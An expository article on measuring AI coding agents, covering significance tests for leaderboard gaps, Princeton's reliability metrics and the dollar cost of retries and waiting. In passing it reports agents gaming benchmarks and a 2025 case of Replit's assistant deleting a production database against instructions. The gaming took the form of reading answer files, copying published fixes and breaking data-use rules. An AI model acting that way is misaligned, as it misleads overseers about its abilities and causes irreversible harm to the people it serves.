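Agent A solved 330 tasks and agent B solved 315, a gap of 3 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is 3.0 points unpaired and 2.1 paired. The 95% interval runs from −2.9 to 8.9 points without pairing and from −1.1 to 7.1 with it. Both include zero, so these results don't establish that A is better.

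The same method applies to Vals AI's top three agents, which finished within four tasks of each other. The evidence for the leader over the third agent would be strongest if the leader solved four tasks the third failed and failed none that the third solved. But if the two were equally good, four disagreements would still all favor the same agent 12.5% of the time. The leader's margin therefore can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whichever tasks each agent solved.

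Wang applied paired comparisons to every pair of agents with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified and found that, with one run per task, the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of a single score. Near 50%, two agents on 500 tasks therefore need to be about 4.4 points apart for the difference to be significant. Repeated runs help paired comparisons more than single scores. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so pairing cancels that shared difficulty, and most of the remaining noise comes from the runs. On the much smaller HumanEval, the smallest significant gap between typical models falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 when scores are also averaged over many runs.

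The error in the gap between two agents' scores also depends on which agents are compared, since similar agents fail more of the same tasks. One error bar per row cannot show this. Leaderboards should publish each agent's result on every task, as SWE-bench does, so that readers can calculate the error for the pair they care about.

### How many runs a small gap needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the whole benchmark and Δ is the true gap, then

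runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the requirements for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment:

| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
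| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the gap between two agents quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Agents that score close to 100% vary less between runs, but the gaps between them are also smaller. For the top two on Vals AI's table, the standard deviation between runs can be at most about 0.8 points. Detecting their gap of 0.6 points could take up to 28 runs each, and 28 runs of Claude Opus 5 alone would cost about $18,000.

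These numbers cover only noise between runs, so nine runs would detect a 2-point gap on these 500 tasks but not necessarily on similar work elsewhere. Miller's version of the formula also includes noise from the choice of tasks. In one example with 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6. In another, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 tasks even with no noise between runs. Miller made up the inputs, and by Wang's measurements, comparing similar models may take far fewer tasks. Even so, a claim that one agent is generally 2 points better than another needs stronger evidence than nine runs of the same tasks.

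### Fifty-two runs of one task

A team often cares about a single job, so it has no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, using a million flights the agents never saw. The original program scored 0.7148. They tested six agents, pairing each of three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models, and ran each agent 52 times.

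The agents' averages ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was larger, at 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents that used the same model on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the best harness from the worst would take 66 runs of each harness with one of these models, 113 with the other, and 39 with a third, larger model.

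Moving from the smaller GLM model to the larger one improved the average by 0.0091. With about 150 valid runs of each model, that improvement was seven standard errors, so there is little doubt that the larger model was better. But a team that ran each model once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one do better.

Running an agent a few times helped much more with getting a good program than with ranking agents. Making three attempts and keeping the best valid one raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. This worked because the team could use a separate set of flights to choose between attempts. It first had to reject attempts that broke the rules on using data. Ten of the 312 runs did so, including the seven with the highest scores.

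The experiment covers only one task with a continuous score, so the run counts don't carry over to a benchmark of 500 pass-or-fail tasks. The programs kept only a third of their improvement on flights from the following year, and more runs scored on the original flights could not have revealed that.

### Intervals and shared ranks

Unlike most leaderboards, SWE-rebench publishes a standard error with every score. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 65.3% ± 0.66, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% ± 1.85 and GLM-5 with 62.8% ± 0.86. The first two are too close to separate. GLM-5 is 2.5 points behind Opus, which is 2.3 times the standard error of the difference and just past the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

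But the published errors seem too small. SWE-rebench reports that Opus solved 34 tasks in all five runs and 40 at least once, so six tasks had mixed results. A standard error calculated from those six tasks is about 1 point, and the same calculation for GLM-5 gives about 1.2. The gap is then only about 1.6 standard errors. The published errors probably differ because a standard deviation calculated from five total scores is itself very uncertain, typically off by about a third. Wang recommends calculating the variance within each task and averaging across tasks. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, that estimate was about 500 times less variable.

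The published errors also cover only noise between runs. With 57 tasks, the standard error of Opus's score as a measure of general ability is about 6 points, so ± 0.66 understates the full uncertainty. Using few tasks is justified because the board is restricted to recent ones that models could not have seen in training.

A leaderboard should give agents the same rank when it can't separate them. Senior SWE-Bench, another coding leaderboard, gives agents different ranks even when their scores are equal. Ehrenberg (2026) describes the benchmark's move to three runs per task, with pass@3 and pass^3, and includes a table that ranks Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first, second and third, although all three score 34.7%.

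A simple rule is to set each agent's rank at one plus the number of agents that are significantly better. If A is significantly better than C, but B isn't significantly different from either, A and B share first place and C is second. A long leaderboard needs a stricter significance threshold than usual because it has many pairs to compare. SWE-rebench's 34 scored rows form 561 pairs, so a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 28 false differences if all the agents were equally good.

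### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

If an evaluator can afford B runs in total, then n tasks with K runs each must satisfy n × K = B. Substituting this into the standard error gives

standard error = √((T × K + R) / B)

For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is smallest when each task is run once. With DeepSWE-preview's figures, running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while running 100 tasks five times each gives 3.7. Adding a new task therefore improves an estimate of general ability more than rerunning an old one.

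Repeated runs are still useful when an evaluator runs out of tasks, since good ones take a lot of work to write and check. They are also needed to estimate pass^k and how much of the noise comes from the runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every task once and a random selection of tasks twice. If the repeated runs mostly agree, the evaluator can justify a narrower interval. In a test on LiveCodeBench with 880 tasks and 1,100 outputs, 220 tasks got a second run. This method gave narrower intervals in 15 of 16 model configurations than choosing the 1,100 outputs at random from five recorded runs per task, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals describe the average over those recorded runs, so they leave out the noise from the choice of tasks.

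Skipping tasks to save money works badly when agents' scores are close. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks an evaluator must run to reach the same conclusions as the full benchmark about which agent is better. The evaluator could reach at most 5% wrong conclusions in each direction and leave up to a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, in which agents operate apps through code, required only 15% of its tasks, but SWE-bench Verified required 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, required fewer tasks when an agent had to lead by 5 or 10 points to count as better than when any lead counted. Huang treats the complete results as correct, although they are noisy too, so some of the last tasks required may only have helped to reproduce chance differences.

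An evaluator can save more by reserving the extra runs for agents with similar scores, since a tenth run of an agent 20 points behind will not change its rank. The evaluator should fix the number of extra runs before anyone sees their results, because repeating a close comparison until one agent pulls ahead will produce too many false winners.

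## Princeton's reliability tracker: four kinds of reliability

Repeating identical runs shows how much an agent's results vary. A team may also want to know whether the agent copes when a tool fails, whether it notices its own mistakes, and how much damage those mistakes do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat all of these as parts of reliability. They belong to the Princeton group whose Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots success against cost, and they divide reliability into four kinds:

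- **Consistency:** the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** it still performs well when the conditions change.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- **Safety:** its failures do limited harm.

The division into four kinds of reliability comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. US aviation regulators, for example, require flight-critical software to run the same way every time, and set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They could learn little about either from an average success rate.

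### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, neither of which tests coding. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The group used only 26 of these tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. They used one harness per benchmark, and neither was a coding product such as Claude Code. Their metrics would work for coding agents, but the models' scores may be different on coding tasks.

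Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The group then reran the tasks with injected faults, with reworded prompts, and with changes to the format of the data and tools. They set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, and warn that this may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. That may not be a serious problem, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores at temperature 0 varied at least as much as scores at higher temperatures.

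Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results and describes several repairs to the GAIA set-up. Before the repairs, agents had access to a file containing the correct answers, and some found copies of the benchmark online. A missing software package also made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet.

This kind of testing takes many runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *New Paper* that an earlier round with 14 models took 500 full benchmark runs, or about 18 for each model on each benchmark.

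### Two agents that solve 60% of their tasks

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If p is the share of runs in which it solves a task, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

consistency on one task = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The outcome consistency of an agent is the average over all tasks. Suppose that agent X always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent Y has a 60% chance on every task:

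| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (pass@1) | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 60% | about 8% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 60% | about 99% |

X is easier to use unattended, and its failures recur, so a developer can investigate them. Retries help only Y, which would solve 94% of tasks within three attempts. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable, for example when a brainstorming tool produces the same ideas every time.

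Five runs would make Y look steadier than it is. By luck, it would solve some tasks in all five runs and others in none, and its measured consistency would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. More runs would reduce this error, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. With K runs per task, an evaluator can correct the error by calculating (K × score − 1)/(K − 1).

The group doesn't make this correction because they chose to describe the runs they observed. Their preprint had a different problem. Its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one that an agent solved four times out of five. Because of this mistake, which four readers pointed out, the preprint's scores of 30% to 75% can't be compared with the tracker's current range of 0.55 to 0.87.

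### Failing every time

Outcome consistency counts repeated failure as consistent, so an agent that fails every task in every run scores 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80, while GPT-5.5 solves 71.1% and scores 0.71. The higher score doesn't mean the first agent is more dependable. The lowest possible score depends on the success rate. However erratic the first agent was, it could not score below (2 × 0.167 − 1)² = 0.44, while the minimum for GPT-5.5 is 0.18.

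Outcome consistency therefore means little without the success rate beside it. Pass^5 is safer to publish by itself, because an agent can't raise it by failing consistently.

The same flaw casts some doubt on the finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but smaller models may simply have more tasks that they fail every time. Showing how many tasks each agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves would help separate the two explanations.

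### Paths and spending

Two runs can both succeed but take different routes, which makes an agent harder to audit. The group scores how similar the routes are in two ways. One compares how often each type of action appears in the two runs, and the other counts how many changes would turn one sequence of actions into the other. If an agent reads, edits and tests in one run but reads, tests and edits in another, the runs score 1 for their mix of actions and 0.33 for their sequence.

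On the tracker, agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their sequence. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions each time but vary the order. However, some of the gap may come from differences in run length. A run with two reads followed by two edits has the same mix as one with a single read followed by a single edit, but their sequence score is only 0.5, even though reads come before edits in both.

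Resource consistency measures how much spending varies between runs of the same task:

resource consistency = exp(−average of (standard deviation / mean))

The average covers resources such as cost, time and calls to the model. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean for cost and 40% for time, the average is 0.3 and the score is e^−0.3 = 0.74. Scores on the tracker run from 0.68 to 0.81, so resource use typically varied by about 20% to 40% of its mean. According to the paper's appendix, this metric covers only successful runs. An agent's score would therefore not fall if it occasionally failed after using a huge number of tokens, and the same is true under SWE-Effi.

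### Faults and rewording

Each robustness metric compares an agent's success rate under changed conditions with its normal rate. For faults, the formula is

fault robustness = min(success rate with faults / normal success rate, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The score is capped at 1 so that a lucky result doesn't count as a bonus. Bad luck still lowers the score, so an agent that the faults don't affect will average slightly below 1.

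To test this, the group's software interferes with 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate limits. Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00, and the group concludes that agents handle technical failures well, but the test may be too easy. In the published pseudocode, the same software then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent gets an error in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would get no errors in about two-thirds of its runs.

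Environment robustness is the same ratio measured after a formatting change, such as renaming `flight_number` to `flightNumber` or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Most agents perform well on this too. They differ more in prompt robustness, which tests reworded instructions, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each prompt, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users.

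Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.83 for prompt robustness on τ-bench but 0.69 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest the gap arises because an airline request allows only a few valid actions, while a small misreading of a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and one rewording names Paris, which answers half the question. Other rewordings could leave out a detail that the agent needs. The paper describes filtering out very short versions and formatting errors, but doesn't mention checking that the meaning stayed the same.

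### Whether an agent knows it has failed

After each task, the group asks the agent how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100%. Calibration measures whether these figures match reality, so that an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the probability that the agent gives a higher figure to a task it solved than to one it failed, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The Brier score reflects both:

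Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", which makes lower scores better.) Consider two agents that each solve 70% of tasks. One reports 70% confidence every time and scores 0.79. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The other reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed, and scores 0.97.

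Newer models have become better calibrated, but not always better at spotting their failures. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows an example on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer agent makes far fewer mistakes, but its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers a person should check.

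The Brier score also rises with the success rate, even if an agent gets no better at predicting its own mistakes. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash solves 80.0% of tasks across the two benchmarks and has a Brier score of 0.81, so its confidence reports are barely more useful than claiming 100% every time. If it reported 80% on every task, it would score 0.84.

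### Safety as a limit

To measure safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. On τ-bench, these include changing a booking without permission, failing to verify a customer's identity and refunding the wrong amount. Financial errors were the most common. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm metric covers only tasks with violations, and weights the worst violation in each as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The two combine into

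safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives a compliance score of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400; higher is better for both. GPT-5.5 therefore broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, and the violations had an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because rare disasters barely change an average. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in 1% of tasks and does no other harm. Its safety score is 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, those deletions would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a small improvement in handling reworded prompts could offset that. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for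 a decline in it.

This is the right approach, but the safety score is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as the agent that deletes records. A hard limit should therefore apply only to severe violations. For example, a coding leaderboard could exclude any agent that deletes data outside its task in more than a stated share of runs.

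Showing that an agent stays below such a limit takes many runs. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if none contains a severe violation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a severe violation, and more if they repeat the same few tasks.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), by Pan, Hong and Xie, also multiplies probability by severity, and notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It adds two kinds of reliability to Princeton's four. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the agent over time. Recoverability matters a great deal for coding because a team can easily undo a bad patch under version control but may never recover a deleted database.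 Pan and colleagues also want incident reports to state how much work the agents did, in task-hours or tool calls, because ten deletions in a hundred tasks would be much worse than ten in a million.

### One score from three kinds

The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness with equal weights. Consistency is itself the average of the outcome, path and resource scores, and the path score is the average of the mix and sequence scores. Predictability is the Brier score alone, and robustness is the average of its three ratios. GPT-5.5's overall score on τ-bench is

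(0.839 + 0.844 + 0.973) / 3 = 0.885

These are its results on the 26 airline tasks, with those of Google's models and of GPT-5.2, from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page:

| Model | Success rate | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
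| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score 0.81 overall, although GPT-5.2 is more consistent and Gemini is more predictable. Outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of the overall score. Across all 15 agents and both benchmarks, overall scores run from 0.69 to 0.87, and predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the top and bottom agents. Since the Brier score rises with the success rate, the ranking partly measures success a second time. Rabanser and colleagues call equal weights a default and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their work.

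Reliability also depends on the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of only 0.61 on GAIA, and an overall score of 0.79.

### Whether reliability lags behind success

The group's main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in success but only small ones in reliability. On τ-bench, for example, the success rate rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. One task that improves from four successes in five runs to five raises outcome consistency by about 0.025, so fewer than two such improvements would equal the whole gain.

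The evidence from Google's models is less clear. On GAIA, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall score is also a poor measure of the trend. Robustness makes up a third of it and was already close to its maximum for many agents, so the overall score could hardly rise as fast as a success rate that started at 17%. However, Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked them for showing slow progress.

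They also acknowledge that reliability may be improving fast, even if it is improving more slowly than success. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Whether more capable agents make it redundant

Rabanser and colleagues disagree with people who expect reliability problems to disappear as models improve. They say this would be true only for an agent that solves every task, which is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, researchers keep building harder benchmarks, and two agents with equal success rates can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues think that in unattended, high-stakes work,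 the way an agent fails would matter until its success rate reached 99.9% to 99.999%.

The objection is partly right about consistency. The best agent in Vals AI's table passes 97% of SWE-bench Verified, and at that success rate outcome consistency can't fall below 0.88. A separate consistency column would therefore do little to distinguish the leading agents. On harder coding benchmarks such as FrontierCode, where the best agents score below 50%, the column could still distinguish them. The objection is much weaker for safety, because an agent that passes 97% of 10,000 tasks still fails 300, and its high success rate doesn't limit the damage it can do when it fails.

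### When a person reviews the work

A team can also accept less reliability if someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but would be unacceptable working alone. They credit human review with making coding assistants popular despite their imperfect reliability. A customer-service agent that issues refunds does so without that review.

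Coding agents fall partly on each side of this distinction. A reviewer can reject a bad patch, but an agent also runs commands while it works, before anyone sees the patch. In 2025, the AI assistant on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness beforehand, although they did not test the product. Review can make up for low consistency in an agent's patches, but an agent with access to live systems needs the same limit on severe violations whether or not anyone reviews its code.

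## Putting waiting time and failure into dollars

The token bill is only part of what a coding agent costs a team. Someone may have to wait for the run, check the result and redo the work if it is wrong. A bad patch that nobody catches can cost far more than the run that produced it. A buyer can add up these costs by putting a dollar value on each.

### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, start from a simple argument about retries. If a model solves a problem with probability R and each attempt costs C, it needs 1/R attempts on average, so

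cost per success = C / R

An agent that costs $1 per run and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success on average. Erol and colleagues compare this figure with the price of hiring an expert, which they estimate from the time a problem takes and the usual hourly rate. For AIME, a mathematics competition, they allow 12 minutes at up to $100 an hour, or up to $20 per problem. A model saves money on a problem only if its cost per success is below the expert's fee.

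Erol and colleagues make this comparison problem by problem, which gives a very different result from dividing one average by another. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77% of its AIME attempts right at about 2 cents each, or less than 3 cents per success. But when they sent each problem to the model or the expert, whichever was cheaper, the average cost was $2.03. Nearly all of that must be expert fees, since three problems out of 30 that the model never solved would account for $2 of it. When they used Indian pay rates, the average fell to 49 cents, although the model's prices and abilities had not changed.

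### When retrying works

Cost per success is a realistic price only if someone can tell when a run has failed and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

The second assumption usually fails when a leaderboard divides total spending by total successes. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) objects that a model may fail the same question every time. Calculating the cost separately for each problem, as Erol and colleagues do, largely avoids this error, but few leaderboards run each task often enough. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Using the measured success rate for each problem lowers that figure to 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the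 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much, since Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems.

To show what happens when nobody can detect failures, Erol and colleagues had a cheap model guess at random on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its cost per correct answer was about $0.0002, far lower than any serious model's, but a user couldn't tell which guesses were right.

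Tests catch most random answers in coding, but they accept some wrong patches. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a hard task, and the tests accept every correct patch and 10% of the wrong ones. One attempt then has a 2% chance of producing a correct patch and a 9.8% chance of producing a wrong one that the tests accept. If the agent makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the tests accept a patch, those chances rise to about 12% and 59%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

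Having a person check the results is safer but adds a cost to every attempt. An agent that always succeeds at $1 per run and one that succeeds 10% of the time at 10 cents per run both cost $1 per success. If a developer spends $6 worth of time checking each result, the first costs $7 per success and the second costs $61. The second also takes ten attempts on average, so the developer waits much longer.

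### Adding the wait to the bill

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, put a price on that wait:

full cost = API bill + w × output tokens / (3,600 × r)

The API bill is the provider's charge for the run, r is how many tokens the model writes per second, and w is the hourly value of the user's time. Sun and colleagues set w at $33.54, the mean US hourly wage across all occupations, or 56 cents a minute. A run that generates 30,000 tokens at 100 per second takes five minutes, so the wait adds $2.80 to the cost of the run.

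They tested eight models on four benchmarks, changing the reasoning effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. Two of the benchmarks, AIME and GPQA, consist of single questions. The other two test coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted each coding task only once per effort level, so some of the differences between levels are noise.

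Waiting was usually the larger expense. On coding tasks that a model solved at every effort level, waiting time made up 58% to 98% of the full cost. For GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest tested effort on SWE-bench Pro, the average bill for these tasks was $1.24, and waiting raised the total to $4.62. At low effort, Sol's bill for the same tasks was 27 cents.

Most models solved more of the Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort, unlike the 2025 models on the Princeton leaderboard, which showed no reliable gain. But on SWE-bench Pro, some of the apparent benefit came from copying the published fix, which agents could find in the project history included in the task containers. Sol read the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, Sol's success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same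 as its score at low effort.

Turning reasoning off could also be expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made an average of 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4.

### Starting low and retrying high

Since low effort is often enough, Sun and colleagues propose a policy of running every task at the lowest reasoning effort, checking the result, and retrying at the highest effort only if it failed. The retry starts afresh, and the policy pays for both runs. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6%, compared with always using the highest effort, and cut the bill by 17.4%. These are the changes in cost for all eight models:

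| Model | Change in API bill | Change in full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The policy cut Terra's bill by 4.8% and its full cost by 19.5%. Waiting made up more than 80% of that full cost, so the policy must have cut Terra's generation time by 20% to 23%. The bill fell less because it also includes input tokens, and a retry has to read the code again from the start.

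The policy saves money when the low-effort first attempts cost less than the high-effort runs they make unnecessary, which depends on how cheap low effort is and how often it succeeds. Low effort isn't cheap with DeepSeek V4 Flash. At worst, every task needs both a low-effort and a high-effort run, so an 88% increase in cost means the low-effort runs cost at least 88% as much as the high-effort ones.

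All eight models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks under the policy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Sun and colleagues combined runs they had already recorded instead of running the policy itself. They counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had solved it, so the policy can never solve fewer tasks than high effort alone. The policy also gets two chances at a task, compared with one for the high-effort agent.

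They address the second problem with a fairer comparison on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks with four recorded runs per task. Here every policy may retry once. The table gives the success rate and average bill per task, and the last column shows what each additional success costs if the first attempt also uses high effort:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Cost per extra success |
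|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $127 |

Two high-effort attempts solve the most tasks with every model. With Luna, they are well worth the money, because low effort rarely works and each extra success costs less than a dollar. With Sol, starting with low effort is better unless a solved task is worth more than about $73. Choosing by cost per success alone would mean giving Sol two low-effort attempts, at $2.83 per success, even though they leave 40% of the tasks unsolved.

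### Listing policies on a leaderboard

A developer can use a policy like this as easily as a single effort level, so leaderboards should give policies their own rows. Readers can't work out a policy's results from the rows for single effort levels. Epoch AI publishes the score, cost, tokens and number of steps for each effort level on Cursor's benchmark, but these averages don't show whether the levels fail on the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76% of the tasks at low effort and 82% at its highest, so a combination of the two could have solved anywhere from 82% to 100%.

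The row should also show which check triggers a retry. Sun and colleagues assume a reliable external check, and they used the benchmark's own verifier in their experiment. But a developer fixing a new bug has no access to hidden tests. A fairer evaluation would let the policy use only the project's own tests or tests the agent writes, and keep the hidden tests for grading the final patch.

Policies without an external check have done less well. Sun and colleagues had models pick an effort level after reading the task description, but this did not consistently beat choosing at random. Zellinger and Thomson tested a policy that sends a mathematics question to a large model only when a smaller model's confidence in its own answer is low. If waiting time is ignored, using the large model for every question was usually better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a policy that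 started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was less accurate than a smaller Llama model but better at detecting its own mistakes. A leaderboard that ranked only single models would have led users to choose the wrong first model. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour, although it had access to the correct answers when grading.

### What a minute of waiting is worth

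The formula in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* assumes that the user does nothing else while the model writes. A developer who reviews other code in the meantime, or runs several agents at once, loses much less working time. If a team queues its tasks overnight, the wait may cost nothing.

The formula can underestimate the cost of waiting when a developer is blocked. The mean wage for US software developers is $71.20 an hour, more than twice the figure Sun and colleagues use. The formula also counts only the time spent generating tokens. It omits time spent queuing at the provider, reading the input, and running tests, which can take longer than generating the tokens.

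The choice of wage had little effect on the saving from starting low. Across the eight models, the median saving on Terminal-Bench was 11.6% at the general wage and 11.5% at the developer wage. Counting the wait at all matters more, because it turns an 8.2% cost increase for Luna into a 5.1% saving.

Switching to other work also has a cost, because the developer needs time to pick up the first task again. If that takes five minutes, each switch costs about $6 at the developer wage. Waiting is cheaper than switching for a three-minute run, which costs $3.56, but not for a 20-minute run, which costs about $24. For a developer with other work to do, the cost of waiting therefore rises with the length of the run only until switching becomes cheaper. Sun and colleagues charge the same rate for every minute, which probably overstates the cost of long runs.

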